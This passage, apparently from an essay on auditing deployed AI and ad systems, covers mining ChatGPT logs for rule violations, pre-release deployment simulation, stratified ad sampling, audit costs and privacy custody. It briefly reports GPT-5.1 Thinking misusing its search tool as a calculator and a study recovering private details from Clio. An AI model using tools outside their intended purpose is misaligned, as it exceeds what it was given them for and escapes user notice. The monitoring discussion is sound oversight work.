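OpenAI has language models search past ChatGPT conversations for moments when the user's mood got worse, then checks whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Conversations where the mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. This method picks up irritation that people never reported, but it can't find errors that people enjoyed or didn't notice.

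A developer can also look for errors before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method that takes real conversations with identifying details removed, has a new model write the next reply, and checks the replies for new kinds of misbehavior and how often they occur. Teams without private logs can do something similar with the public WildChat dataset. OpenAI found that WildChat preserves much of the information about how common different failures are. Its conversations also revealed a behavior specific to GPT-5.1 Thinking, which had learned to use its search tool as a calculator. Users would have had little reason to report this, since the answer could still be right.

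An ad company could replay old conversations through a new ad system in the same way and have people judge the ads before release. This would show whether the new system matches ads less well than the old one, but not how the ads affect what people do next.

### Where to look, and who should hold the data

A purely random sample consists mostly of easy cases. An operator can sample more heavily from pages where topic and purpose are likely to differ, such as repair guides, and then weight the results by each page type's true share of traffic.

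For example, let repair pages make up 1 percent of traffic, with a mismatch rate of 60 percent there and 10 percent elsewhere. A random sample of 1,000 ads would include about ten from repair pages, too few to estimate their rate within 30 points. If the operator takes 200 ads from repair pages and 800 from the rest, it can estimate the repair rate to within about 7 points. The overall estimate,

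0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 10% = 10.5%,

becomes only slightly less precise. Some of the budget should still go to an ordinary random sample, because the operator's ideas about where errors occur may be wrong.

The expense of looking for these errors is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a Clio run cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations in 2024, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Human labels cost far more per case, but a few hundred every month would be a small expense for a large ad business. The larger obstacles are the revenue a company loses when it acts on the results and the loss of privacy for the people whose conversations it analyzes.

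Target avoids much of the privacy problem because MOSS uses product information and common search terms, not shoppers' records. To judge what someone wanted, an ad company needs the conversation, which may be about an illness or a divorce. Removing names and grouping people helps but doesn't guarantee privacy. An outside audit failed to identify anyone in the data from Anthropic's pilot. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) recovered private details of invented medical conversations from a local copy of Clio, and argues that the audit doesn't rule out such leaks.

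Copying conversations to more places adds to the risk, which is a good reason to leave them with the company that already has them. But that company also has the most to lose from a bad result. Anthropic's pilot partly addresses this problem. The conversations stayed on Anthropic's servers, while the outside groups chose the questions, received only summaries and could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic kept the right to review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. It says the process was slow and took a lot of staff time, so it may be hard to repeat often.

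Business customers may be able to keep their own data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a plan in which the customer controls the cloud storage holding the data Anthropic needs to detect misuse. A similar arrangement could let a shop that buys a recommender from a supplier check the supplier's claims against its own records. It wouldn't help advertisers on ChatGPT, who have no right to see the conversations.

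An outside auditor could choose a random sample of showings, OpenAI could have people label them under the auditor's instructions, and the auditor could publish the mismatch rate with its margin of error. To check the labels, the auditor would need to read some of the conversations, ideally from people who had agreed to it. Those people could also say what they had been trying to do, which can't be established from logs alone.
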